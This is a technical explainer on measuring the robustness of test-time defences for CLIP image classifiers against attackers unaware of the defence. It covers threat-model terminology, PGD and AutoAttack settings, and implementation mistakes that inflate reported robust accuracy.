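# Measuring the robustness of test-time defences against attackers who do not know of them

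## Test-time defences and the attacker who does not know of them

A test-time defence runs while a trained image classifier is in use and tries to restore correct predictions on images that an attacker has altered, without retraining the classifier. It may blur the image, add noise to it, shift the numerical features that the classifier computes from it, or adjust the text prompts that some classifiers use. Researchers often measure such a defence with an oblivious attack. They alter images to fool the classifier alone, as an attacker unaware of the defence would, then apply the defence and record the percentage of images that are classified correctly. This is the usual test for defences of CLIP, an image-text model that OpenAI released in 2021 and the focus of much recent work on test-time defences. The percentage depends a great deal on how the experimenter sets up the attack and which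 images are counted.

### Adversarial examples, budgets and accuracy

Neural networks that classify images well can fail on images altered in ways a person doesn't notice. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) takes a natural image $x$ that the classifier correctly labels $l$, and defines an adversarial example as an image $x'$ close to $x$ that the classifier labels differently. An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong label beforehand, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

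Researchers measure how close an altered image is to the original in several ways. The $L_0$ distance counts the pixels that changed, the $L_2$ distance is the Euclidean distance, and the $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the greatest distance the attacker may go. CLIP papers usually use $L_\infty$ and write the budget as a fraction of 255, because an ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. With a budget of 4/255, the attacker can raise or lower every colour value by up to four units. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that such limits match real threats poorly, but they expect a model that fails within them to fail under more realistic conditions too.

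Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly after the attack, though papers differ on which images they attack and count. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, measured an average clean accuracy of 66.52% over 12 datasets for CLIP without any defence. Average robust accuracy was 3.40% under attack with a budget of 1/255 and 0.07% with a budget of 4/255.

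Strictly speaking, robustness concerns the worst image within the budget. Carlini and colleagues write it as an average, over test images $x$ with true labels $y$, of the highest loss that any permitted change can cause:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\epsilon} L(h(x'),y)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the classifier, $D$ is the chosen distance, and the loss $L$ measures how wrong the prediction is. Computing that maximum exactly is usually intractable, so the experimenter runs an attack and uses the worst image it finds. A poor attack misses adversarial examples, so measured robust accuracy is, if anything, too high. A high figure can therefore come from a good defence or a poor attack.

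### Zero-shot classification with CLIP

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers, a feature vector, in a shared space. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced the model, describes the training: the two encoders learn to give an image and its own caption similar vectors, and an image and other captions dissimilar ones. The training set held 400 million image-text pairs. To use CLIP as a classifier, one writes each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", encodes the resulting sentences, and picks the class whose sentence lies nearest to the image. With $f(x)$ for the image's vector and $t_k$ for the text vector of class $k$, the probability of class $k$ is

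$$p(k\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\cos(f(x),t_k)/\gamma)}{\sum_j \exp(\cos(f(x),t_j)/\gamma)}$$

where $\cos$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and the temperature $\gamma$ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the nearest class. The method is "zero-shot" because CLIP needs no labelled examples from the dataset at hand. An attacker who alters only the image leaves the text vectors where they are, so the whole attack consists in moving $f(x)$ until some wrong sentence lies nearest.

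One remedy is adversarial finetuning, which retrains the image encoder on attacked images. It is slow and lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The three finetuned versions of CLIP that Malik and colleagues tested had clean accuracies between 43% and 54%, compared with 66.52% for the original. Their robust accuracies were only 23% to 31% at a budget of 1/255. Developers also reuse CLIP's image encoder for search, object detection and other tasks, and a retrained encoder may do worse on them. Test-time defences avoid this problem because they leave the encoder unchanged.

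### Kinds of test-time defence

The oldest and simplest kind is the input transformation, which alters the image before classification. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, write the defended prediction as $h(g(x))$, where $g$ is the transformation and $h$ the classifier. They tested five transformations on ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes. Reducing the colour depth to 3 bits and compressing the image as a JPEG both remove small variations in pixel values. Total variance minimisation keeps a random selection of the pixels and reconstructs the smoothest image consistent with them. Image quilting rebuilds the picture from 5 × 5 patches taken from a database of a million patches of clean images, so the result contains none of the pixels the attacker changed. Cropping and rescaling keeps most of the perturbation but changes its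 position and size.

Cropping worked best in Guo and colleagues' first experiment, in which the attacker did not know of the transformations. They cut 30 random crops of 90 × 90 pixels from each 224 × 224 image, enlarged them to full size and averaged the predictions. This is a transformation ensemble, a defence that classifies several altered copies of an image and combines the answers. It gave the right label for 40% to 60% of the attacked images, compared with 30% to 40% for total variance minimisation and quilting. The upper limit was 76%, the classifier's accuracy on clean images.

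Purification aims to turn the attacked image back into something like a clean one, often using a second, generative network. MagNet, an early related defence described in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2018), is built around an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder has learned from ordinary images, its reconstruction tends to look like one and to lose small perturbations. A separate detector rejects images that lie too far from the training data. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) describes CLIPure, a defence for CLIP that purifies the image's feature vector rather than its pixels.

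Croce, Gowal and colleagues use "purification" more broadly. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), they apply "input purification" to any defence that optimises the input at test time, and "model adaptation" to those that optimise the model's parameters or internal activations for each input. Their definition of purification also covers the next kind of defence, the counterattack.

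A counterattack adds a perturbation of its own to the image. Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, proposed the best-known version for CLIP, TTC (test-time counterattacks). The defender does not know the true label and so cannot steer the image towards it. TTC pushes the image's features as far as possible from where they are:

$$\delta_{\text{ttc}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon_{\text{ttc}}}\;\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|$$

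The reasoning is that a successful attack has trapped the image in a small bad region of feature space, so moving it almost anywhere else helps. The same push harms a clean image, so Xing and colleagues include a gate, a test that switches the correction on only for inputs that look attacked. They had noticed that faint random noise moves the features of attacked images less than those of clean images, an effect they call "false stability". TTC adds a little noise and measures how far the features move relative to their length. If the ratio is 0.2 or more, it stops and leaves only the noise on the image. Otherwise it takes two optimisation steps within a budget of 4/255 and adds a weighted average of the noise and the two successive perturbations, with about 87% of the weight on the last. Among later counterattacks, DOC explores more diverse directions and MAC draws on several augmented views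 of the image.

Feature correction works on the feature vector directly. The defender makes $M$ copies of the image, adds fresh Gaussian noise $\eta_i$ at strength $\sigma$ to each, and averages their features into an anchor. The image's own features then move along the line towards it:

$$\tilde f(x)=f(x)+\alpha\,[\,f_{\text{anchor}}(x)-f(x)\,],\qquad f_{\text{anchor}}(x)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} f(x+\sigma\eta_i)$$

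At $\alpha=0$ the features stay unchanged, at $\alpha=1$ the anchor replaces them, and above 1 they move past the anchor. Noise tends to move an attacked image's features part of the way back towards those of clean images, and setting $\alpha$ above 1 moves them further in the same direction. AOM (anchor-guided one-step linear movement) applies this to every input, and Defend-CLIP adds a gate. In the configuration that Malik and colleagues tested, both use a fixed noise strength of 0.1 and $\alpha=1.2$.

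ReACT-CLIP, Malik and colleagues' own defence, chooses the noise strength separately for each image. It measures how far the image's features move under weak noise and under stronger noise, and computes the relative increase $r$ from the first to the second. More heavily attacked images tend to have a larger $r$, and the defence sets the noise strength to $\sigma=0.03+0.042\,r$. The gate adds to $r$ a measure of how much CLIP's predicted probabilities change when the image is mildly distorted, and the defence corrects the image only if the sum is at least 0.7.

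Gates matter because each of these corrections can make a correct prediction wrong. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Beyond False Stability*, found that false stability reverses under strong noise, where the features of attacked images move much further than those of clean ones. They used this difference to gate existing defences. With the gate, the average of clean and robust accuracy on eight datasets rose from 65.7% to 71.4% for TTC and from 68.4% to 73.2% for AOM.

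Prompt tuning adjusts the prompt for each test image rather than the image's features. R-TPT (robust test-time prompt tuning) makes several augmented views of the image and tunes the text prompt until CLIP's prediction on each view is more confident, then combines the views, giving more weight to the reliable ones. TAPT also tunes an image prompt, a set of adjustable inputs to the image encoder, and is designed to bring the attacked image's features closer to those of clean images. Fu and Zhang class prompt tuning separately as "test-time adaptation" because it updates parameters during use, and they call counterattacks and feature correction "training-free".

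### The oblivious test in three steps

The procedure for an oblivious test is the same for all these defences:

1. Attack the undefended model $h$: for each image $x$ with true label $y$, find a perturbation within the budget that raises $h$'s loss, and save the result $x'$.
2. Apply the defence to $x'$.
3. Score: check whether the defended prediction equals $y$, and report the share of images for which it does.

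The first step does not use the defence, so the attack is no harder to compute when the defence is random or slow, or has no usable gradient. The same attacked images can also be used to test any number of defences of the same model, which saves a good deal of computation.

A classifier for two-pixel images is enough to show the drawback. Suppose that it computes the score $3a-2b-0.42$ from the pixel values $a$ and $b$, and that a positive score is the correct answer. The image (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.08, so the classifier is right by a small margin. The defence replaces both pixels with their average, a crude blur. The attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.1.

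An oblivious attacker considers only the classifier. The score rises with $a$ and falls with $b$, so the most damaging change is to lower $a$ and raise $b$ by the full budget. The resulting image, (0.4, 0.6), scores −0.42 and is clearly misclassified. The defence then averages the two pixels, which restores the image to (0.5, 0.5) and the score to 0.08, so the defence looks perfect.

An attacker who knows of the averaging works out what the defended system computes. The defence sets both pixels to their average $m$, so the score is $3m-2m-0.42 = m-0.42$, and darkening both pixels lowers it. The image (0.4, 0.4) passes through the averaging unchanged and scores −0.02, so the attack succeeds.

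| Image | Score without the defence | Score after averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Original (0.5, 0.5) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Oblivious attack (0.4, 0.6) | −0.42 | 0.08 |
| Attack with knowledge of the averaging (0.4, 0.4) | −0.02 | −0.02 |

A larger budget would not help the oblivious attacker, because moving the two pixels by equal amounts in opposite directions never changes their average. The defence therefore appears fully robust at every budget in the oblivious test. Averaging does give some protection, since it raises the budget needed to turn the score negative from just above 0.016 to a little more than 0.08 for the informed attacker, about five times as much. But the oblivious test cannot show that limit, because its result would be the same for a defence that stopped every attack.

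Both attackers in the example know the classifier completely, including the coefficients 3 and −2 and the constant 0.42. They differ only in whether they know that the averaging exists.

### What the attacker knows

An attacker can know a great deal about the model and nothing about the defence, but the literature has no settled terms for this distinction. Carlini and Wagner offer the clearest scheme, adopted from Biggio and colleagues. They wrote it for detectors, which are defences that reject suspicious images instead of correcting them. A zero-knowledge attacker makes adversarial examples on the unsecured model and does not know that a detector is in place. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the type of detector and how it was trained but does not have the trained detector itself, so this attacker trains a substitute and attacks that, hoping the examples will also fool the real one. A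 perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters and looks for images that fool the classifier and detector together.

Carlini and Wagner also explain that a defence that fails against the zero-knowledge attacker will fail against the other two, since they could mount the same attack. The limited-knowledge test is worth running only if the zero-knowledge attack has failed and the perfect-knowledge attack has succeeded. Of the ten detectors they examined, six were significantly less effective than believed against a zero-knowledge attacker, so even this mild test can expose a weak defence.

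Passing a test against a zero-knowledge attacker, who does not know of the defence, is weaker evidence than failing one. One of the ten detectors that Carlini and Wagner studied adds an extra class to the classifier for adversarial images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of the zero-knowledge attacker's images. When Carlini and Wagner attacked the secured classifier directly, they succeeded every time, and the average $L_2$ distance they needed grew only from 2.05 to 2.26.

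Other authors describe much the same zero-knowledge attacker under different names. In the experiment that Guo and colleagues call "gray-box", the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters but is unaware of the defence. *Language Guided Adversarial Purification* (2023) uses the term "preprocessor blind". Lu and colleagues call an attack "oblivious" when the attacker makes examples on an undefended network and sends them to the same network behind an unknown defence. They also class this as "black-box", although the attacker holds the whole network, and reserve "gray-box" for an attacker who knows which defence is in place but not its exact parameters. "Gray-box" results therefore concern different attackers depending on which group's definition is used.

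*Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations* (Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues, 2017) describes attackers who know less about the model itself. In its "classifier mismatch" setting, the attacker has the original classifier's training data, architecture and training settings, but not its weights. Unaware of the defence, the attacker trains a copy, makes adversarial examples on it and submits them to the real system. In the "architecture mismatch" setting, the attacker does not know the architecture either and trains a different model on whatever part of the data is available. The paper's defence also requires the owner to train a new classifier on transformed data, so even a perfect copy of the original would differ from the system in use. With a test-time defence, the undefended model remains inside the defended system, and an oblivious attacker can have its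 exact weights.

| Setting | Attacker's access to the undefended model | Attacker's knowledge of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Zero knowledge (Carlini and Wagner) | Full | None |
| Gray-box (Guo and colleagues) | Full | None |
| Oblivious (Lu and colleagues) | Full | None |
| Classifier mismatch (Bhagoji and colleagues) | A copy, trained on the same data | None |
| Architecture mismatch (Bhagoji and colleagues) | A different model, trained on part of the data | None |
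| Limited knowledge (Carlini and Wagner) | Full | The method, but not the trained detector |
| Perfect knowledge (Carlini and Wagner) | Full | Full |

The term "white-box" causes the most confusion. For Carlini and colleagues, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the defence. In the papers on CLIP defences, the term often describes an attacker who has CLIP's weights and gradients but does not know of the defence. Both uses are defensible, but a reader who sees "robust to white-box attacks" in a paper on CLIP should check which model the attack ran on.

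### The threat model in recent CLIP papers

A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. Carlini and colleagues regard it as part of the defence, because without one no experiment could disprove the claim that the defence works. Malik and colleagues describe the current convention for CLIP using the same three categories.

The attack is untargeted, meaning that the attacker tries to make plain CLIP, the undefended zero-shot classifier, give any wrong label. The attacker does not separately try to fool the system that the user runs.

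The attacker has the weights and gradients of both encoders, the prompt templates, the class names and the formula that turns similarities into probabilities. The attacker does not know whether any defence will follow, or any of its settings, which for ReACT-CLIP include the noise strengths, the number of noisy copies, the value of $\alpha$ and the threshold of the gate. Malik and colleagues report that the papers on TTC, AOM, Defend-CLIP, DOC, MAC and R-TPT all adopt the same convention. Not all work on CLIP gives the attacker the prompts, however. Xing and colleagues mention a training-based defence whose threat model includes access to the model but not to the user's prompts.

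In the main experiments on ReACT-CLIP, the attacker has an $L_\infty$ budget of 1/255, 4/255, 8/255 or 16/255. The main attack is PGD-10, which takes ten steps of projected gradient descent, each nudging the image in the direction that raises the loss. Malik and colleagues also ran a version with 100 steps and two other attacks, C&W and AutoAttack, all of them on undefended CLIP.

They justify the convention by noting that anyone can download CLIP, but an outsider may not know what a particular user has added to it. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying such an attacker, and *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) calls the case "not an interesting scenario". Whoever is right, a paper that states the convention openly makes clear what it is claiming. By Carlini and colleagues' own rule, an attack outside a defence's stated threat model may show that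 the defence is of little practical use, but it does not refute the original claim.

The designers of ReACT-CLIP had examples of the attack to work from, although the attacker had none of the defence. Malik and colleagues describe the arrangement as symmetrical because the attacker does not see the defence's settings and the defender, who keeps the same settings for every budget and dataset, does not see the attacker's budget. This is only partly true, since they set the two numbers in the rule $\sigma=0.03+0.042\,r$ by generating PGD-10 attacks on Caltech256 at 1/255, 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 and finding the best noise strength for each. The main results use the same attack at the same four budgets, and Caltech256 is one of the 12 test datasets. Accuracy also held up in further runs at 24/255 and 32/255, which makes it less likely that the rule merely fits the four budgets used to set it.

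## Setting up the PGD attack on the undefended model

Most oblivious tests use projected gradient descent (PGD) to make the attacked images. PGD changes an image in small steps. At each step it computes how the classifier's loss responds to every pixel value, moves each value slightly in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has left the budget. The procedure takes about a dozen lines of code, and many mistakes in them weaken the attack without causing an error message, which makes the defence look better than it is.

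### The update rule

For a natural image $x$ with true label $y$ and an undefended model $h$, PGD computes

$$x^{(0)}=\Pi(x+u),\qquad u_i\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(-\epsilon,\epsilon)$$

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(h(x^{(k)}),y\big)\Big)$$

and returns $x^{(K)}$ after $K$ updates.

The loss $L$ is usually the cross-entropy, $-\log p(y\mid x)$, which is close to zero when the classifier is confident of the true class and grows as that confidence falls. To attack CLIP, the attacker encodes the class sentences once and computes the gradient through the image encoder alone.

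The sign function keeps only the sign of each derivative, so every pixel value with a non-zero derivative moves by exactly $\alpha$. This suits an $L_\infty$ budget, which limits each value separately. For a small step, the loss rises by about $\alpha$ times the sum of the absolute derivatives, and no other move of the same $L_\infty$ size raises it more. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so many tiny contributions add up to a large increase in the loss.

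The projection $\Pi$ clips each pixel value to within $\epsilon$ of the original, and then to the valid range from 0 to 1. A pure white pixel can therefore only get darker. The order of the two steps does not matter, because the original value lies within both ranges.

The two-pixel classifier from the previous section, with its score of $3a-2b-0.42$, illustrates the rule. With a budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.025, the attack starts from the image (0.5, 0.5) itself. Each step decreases $a$ and increases $b$ by 0.025, which lowers the score by 0.125. The first step brings the score from 0.08 to −0.045, so the classifier is already wrong. After four steps the image is (0.4, 0.6) and the score is −0.42. Further steps change nothing, because the projection undoes them.

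A real network is not linear, so the gradient at the natural image can point towards a poor local maximum of the loss. The random start $u$ helps avoid this, as do restarts, which repeat the whole attack from new random points. The experimenter counts an image as broken if any run fools the classifier, and saves the successful version with the highest loss. Plain PGD returns the last image of a run even when an earlier one had a higher loss, so it is safer to keep the image with the highest loss from each run.

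### Step size and reach

In $K$ steps, a pixel value can change by at most $K\alpha$, so reaching the edge of the budget from the original value requires $K\alpha\ge\epsilon$. With a random start, a value may begin at one edge when the gradient points to the other, and crossing the whole range requires $K\alpha\ge 2\epsilon$.

With $\alpha=1/255$ and $\epsilon=4/255$, four steps can move a pixel from its original value to the edge of the allowed range, and eight can move it from one edge to the other. PGD-10 can therefore cross the whole range with two steps left over, provided the gradient keeps the same sign throughout. With the same step size and a budget of 16/255, ten steps cannot move a pixel from its original value to the edge.

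| Step size | Budget | Steps | Greatest distance | Reaches the edge from the centre | Crosses the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 4/255 | 10 | 2.5ε | Yes | Yes |
| 1/255 | 8/255 | 10 | 1.25ε | Yes | No |
| 1/255 | 16/255 | 10 | 0.625ε | No | No |
| ε/4 | Any | 10 | 2.5ε | Yes | Yes |
| ε/4 | Any | 100 | 25ε | Yes | Yes |

A random start makes the shortfall at 16/255 worse. Even if the gradient never changes sign, only 31% of the values start close enough to reach the edge in the direction of the attack. On average, a value ends about 8.4/255 from the original in the intended direction, roughly half the stated budget.

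This matters most when an experimenter raises the budget without changing the step size. Starting from the natural image, ten steps of 1/255 produce the same attacked image at budgets of 10/255, 16/255 and 32/255, because they can change each pixel by at most 10/255. A graph of robust accuracy would be flat from 10/255 onwards, and a reader could easily mistake this for evidence that the defence withstands large perturbations.

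Tying the step size to the budget solves the problem. Kim and Um (2026), who proposed the counterattack MAC in *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, use $\alpha=\epsilon/4$ and describe it as common practice. Ten steps of this size can cover a distance of $2.5\epsilon$ at any budget.

A good attack needs enough reach, but reach is not sufficient, because the step can also be too large. If $\alpha$ is $2\epsilon$ or more, every value whose derivative is not zero lands on one edge of its range after every step, so the attack cannot settle on values in between. This mistake is easy to make at a budget of 1/255, where a step of 2/255 looks small but is twice the budget.

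### APGD and AutoAttack

Auto-PGD (APGD), which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, chooses the step size automatically. It starts with a step of $2\epsilon$, large enough to cross the whole range at once, and checks its progress at fixed points in the run. In a run of 100 steps, the first checks come after steps 22, 41 and 57. At each check, APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since the last check and the step size did not change there. After halving, it continues from the best image found so far. Each update also carries over a quarter of the previous movement, which smooths the path. The user must still choose the budget, the number of steps, the number of restarts and the loss.

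The choice of loss can matter a good deal. Cross-entropy depends on the scale of the classifier's scores, and when the classifier is very confident its gradient can become so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The sign is then zero too, and the pixel does not move. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) avoids this. With $z_i$ for the score of class $i$ before conversion to a probability, and $z_{\pi_1}\ge z_{\pi_2}\ge z_{\pi_3}$ for the three highest scores, it is

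$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

The numerator is the true class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Multiplying all the scores by a constant leaves the ratio unchanged, so CLIP's temperature cancels out. The formula needs at least three classes, so it can't be used on PCAM, a two-class medical dataset often used to test CLIP.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity, in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, compared loss functions for attacking adversarially trained classifiers, using 100 steps and a budget of 8/255. On one CIFAR-100 model, APGD with cross-entropy left 44.06% of the images correctly classified, and APGD with DLR left 39.59%. Targeted APGD, which tries several wrong classes in turn, left 38.81% but took 1,241 seconds instead of about 215. A hybrid that used cross-entropy to initialise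 the attack and DLR afterwards left 39.00% in 215 seconds. The gap of more than five points between APGD with cross-entropy and targeted APGD came from the loss and the targeting, since the model, budget and number of steps were the same.

AutoAttack, also from Croce and Hein's 2020 work, is a fixed sequence of attacks. The standard version runs:

1. untargeted APGD with cross-entropy;
2. targeted APGD with a targeted form of DLR, aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes;
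3. a targeted version of FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction;
4. Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, using the classifier's scores but no gradients.

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if it survives all four. On undefended CLIP, few images are left after the first attack, so the other three can add little to an oblivious test.

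### Mistakes that weaken the attack

Before an image enters CLIP's encoder, the standard preprocessing normalises it by subtracting an average from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.27. If the code applies the attack budget to the normalised values, a change of 4/255 there changes the pixels by only about 1.1/255, little more than a quarter of the stated budget. Treating normalisation as the first layer of the model and attacking the pixels before it avoids this problem. Kim and Um state that they perturb images in the range from 0 to 1 with a budget of $\epsilon/255$, so their budget applies to the pixels.

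The opposite mistake is to clip normalised values to between 0 and 1, which turns everything darker than mid-grey into mid-grey. Accuracy then falls because the clipping has damaged the image. Running the attack code with a budget of zero reveals the error, since the resulting accuracy should equal the clean accuracy.

Resizing an image after the attack can weaken the attack. For example, if the attack raises and lowers neighbouring pixels by four units in a checkerboard pattern, halving the image's width and height by averaging 2 × 2 blocks cancels the changes exactly. The resizing acts as an unintended input transformation, and its benefit is included in the defence's score. The attack should either run on the image at its final size or include the resizing in the gradient computation.

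For small images, the order of resizing and perturbing also changes how many values the attacker controls. CLIP's preprocessing enlarges CIFAR-10 images from 32 × 32 pixels to 224 × 224, so an attacker who perturbs the enlarged image controls 49 times as many values as one who perturbs the original. Both threat models are reasonable, but results from one do not carry over to the other. Xing and colleagues found that preprocessing significantly affected finetuned models' results on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL10, and they used CLIP's recommended pipeline for every dataset.

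Saving attacked images as ordinary 8-bit files rounds every pixel value to a whole unit of 1/255. At a budget of 4/255, the rounding error is at most half a unit, or one eighth of the budget. At 1/255, it can be half the budget, and any change smaller than half a unit disappears. Truncating is worse than rounding, because a value that should be 128 may be stored as 127.99998 and become 127, which wipes out a one-unit increase. Keeping the images in memory as floating-point numbers avoids this. If the threat model requires real image files, the experimenter should save the images, reload them and measure the undefended model on the reloaded copies.

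The attack must use the same class sentences as the scoring. Recent papers use slightly different templates. Kim and Um use "a photo of [CLASS]", while *TAME* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds "a type of pet" to the sentence for the Pets dataset. If the attack and the scoring use different sentences, the attack pushes the image away from slightly the wrong text vector. A class list in a different order is far worse, because the attack then raises the loss for a class other than the true one and may leave the prediction correct. The usual threat model for CLIP assumes that the attacker knows the prompts, so there is no reason to weaken the attack in this way.

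The temperature is easy to leave out as well. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to the cosine for a wrong class $k$ is $p_k/\gamma$, so the attack pulls the image towards each wrong class in proportion to its probability. Released CLIP models have a temperature of about 0.01, so a wrong class whose cosine is 0.1 higher than another's has about 22,000 times its probability, and nearly all the pull is towards the wrong classes with the highest cosines. With no temperature the ratio is only 1.1, and the attack pulls the image almost equally towards every wrong class, including those the model has no chance of predicting. Xing and colleagues print the probability formula without a temperature, though their code may include one. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a temperature.

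### Checking the attack before adding the defence

All of these mistakes tend to show up in the undefended model's accuracy on the attacked images. CLIP was not trained against adversarial examples, so a sound attack at the usual budgets should bring this accuracy to about zero. If more steps and restarts lower it further, the original attack had not converged, which means it stopped before finding adversarial examples that exist within its budget.

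Xing and colleagues' results pass the test at one budget and fall short at another. PGD-10 left CLIP with an average accuracy of 0.09% over 16 datasets at 4/255, but 2.70% at 1/255. A remainder of 2.70% could mean that some images have no adversarial example within so small a budget. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FPT-Noise*, provide evidence against that. They report the same 2.70% for PGD-10 and only 0.07% for standard AutoAttack at the same budget. The pattern holds for all five versions of CLIP they tested:

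| Version of CLIP | Accuracy under PGD-10 at 1/255 | Accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 2.70% | 0.07% |
| ViT-B/16 | 4.02% | 0.10% |
| ViT-L/14 | 6.25% | 0.10% |
| ResNet50 | 3.15% | 0.20% |
| ResNet101 | 3.28% | 0.20% |

The averages hide large differences between datasets. On Caltech101, CLIP's accuracy was 85.66% on clean images, 14.67% under PGD-10 and 0.30% under AutoAttack. On STL10, it was 11.0% under PGD-10 and 0.00% under AutoAttack. PGD-10 thus failed on about one in six of the Caltech101 images that CLIP had classified correctly. A defence has an advantage on those images because it only has to avoid spoiling them. TTC scored 65.78% on Caltech101 in this test, and up to 14.67 points of that may come from images that needed no repair. The check should therefore cover each dataset separately.

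Two short attacks can agree without having converged. Xing and colleagues also ran a ten-step Carlini–Wagner attack at 1/255, which left CLIP with 3.54% accuracy, close to the PGD figure and about as far from AutoAttack's. Running many steps does not guarantee convergence either. When Wang and colleagues ran PGD with 100 steps, CLIP ViT-B/32 still had an average accuracy of 3.6% over 11 datasets, including 22.9% on Caltech101. AutoAttack reduced both figures to 0.0%.

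The step size may explain this. Wang and colleagues used the default PGD settings of TorchAttacks, a library whose default step is 2/255 whatever the budget. They list budgets of 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, but their main results tables do not give the budget. If it was 1/255, the step was twice the budget, and the attack could only move each pixel between the two ends of its allowed range. Kim and Um also used 100 steps, with a step size of $\alpha=\epsilon/4$ and a budget of 4/255, and CLIP's average accuracy fell to 0.0%.

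An accuracy near zero shows that the attack works on the undefended model. The saved images fool $h$, so any that the defence then classifies correctly are ones it has corrected. The accuracy doesn't measure how hard those images are to repair. The attacked image in the two-pixel example passes this check, yet averaging repairs it.

Two attacks can also both reduce the undefended model's accuracy to zero but lead to very different accuracies once a defence is in place. Nie and colleagues ran PGD and APGD at 4/255 on six general object datasets, and CLIP's accuracy was 0.0% under both. With the TTC defence, accuracy was 14.7% under PGD and 0.6% under APGD. Once accuracy reaches zero, it cannot show whether an attack has become stronger, but the average loss can, so the loss is worth recording too. However, the loss measures only the attack's effect on $h$, and a particular defence may still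 easily correct an image with a very high loss.

### Settings in recent papers

Five papers on CLIP defences from 2025 and 2026 show how much the settings vary. The last column gives the accuracy of undefended CLIP under PGD, averaged over the datasets each paper used.

| Paper | Version of CLIP | PGD steps and budget | PGD step size | AutoAttack | Undefended accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
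| Xing and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 10 at 1/255; 10 at 4/255 | Not given | Not reported | 2.70%; 0.09% |
| Deng and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 10 at 1/255 | Not given | Standard version, 1/255 | 2.70% |
| Kim and Um | ViT-B/32 | 100 at 4/255 | ε/4 | Standard version, 4/255 | 0.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | ViT-B/32 | 100; budget not given in the results table | TorchAttacks default | Yes; version not given | 3.6% |
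| Nie and colleagues | ViT-B/16 | 10 at 1/255; 50 at 4/255 | Not given | APGD only, 50 steps, 4/255 | 1.0%; 0.0% |

Kim and Um give the fullest account of their attack. They report the step size, the pixel range, a random start and one restart, and they used 10 steps instead of 100 for the ResNet versions of CLIP. Most of the other papers don't give enough detail to work out how far the attack could move within its budget.

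Papers also differ in what they mean by "AutoAttack". Deng and colleagues ran the standard version, as did Kim and Um, but Nie and colleagues explain in an appendix that they used only APGD, one of its component algorithms. The figures from Nie and colleagues are therefore not directly comparable with results from the full sequence.

The label "PGD-10 at 1/255" does not fully specify an attack. Deng and colleagues and Nie and colleagues both used it for CLIP ViT-B/16 on the same 16 datasets, but the undefended model's accuracy under attack was 4.02% in one paper and 1.0% in the other. Differences in prompts or preprocessing could account for some of the gap, since the clean accuracies also differ, at 65.56% and 63.6%. So could a difference in step size, which neither paper gives.

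## Choosing the number of attack steps

Extra steps make PGD stronger against the undefended model. If the experimenter keeps the highest-loss image found so far, the loss on that model never falls as the run goes on. Once a defence processes the image, however, accuracy may fall or rise as the attack gets longer, so a 100-step test is not always stricter than a 10-step test. Many papers still report a single step count. Xing and colleagues used 10 steps in their main tests of TTC, and Wang and colleagues used 100.

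### How extra steps can help the defence

Each PGD step raises the loss of the undefended model, $L(h(x),y)$. With an input transformation $g$ in place, the score depends on $L(h(g(x)),y)$ instead. A small step changes that second loss by roughly

$$\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(h(x),y)\big)\cdot\nabla_x L(h(g(x)),y)$$

The step also hurts the defended model if this product is positive, but repairs some of the earlier damage if it is negative. The sign can change during a run because both gradients change as the attack alters the image.

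This happens in a variant of the earlier two-pixel classifier. Let the score be $a-0.42+5(a-0.41)(b-a)$. A positive score is again the correct answer, and the defence again replaces both pixels with their average. The attack starts from (0.5, 0.5) with a budget of 0.1 and a step size of 0.025.

| Steps | Attacked image | Score without the defence | Score after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.08 | 0.08 |
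| 2 | (0.45, 0.45) | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 4 | (0.4, 0.4) | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 8 | (0.4, 0.5) | −0.025 | 0.03 |
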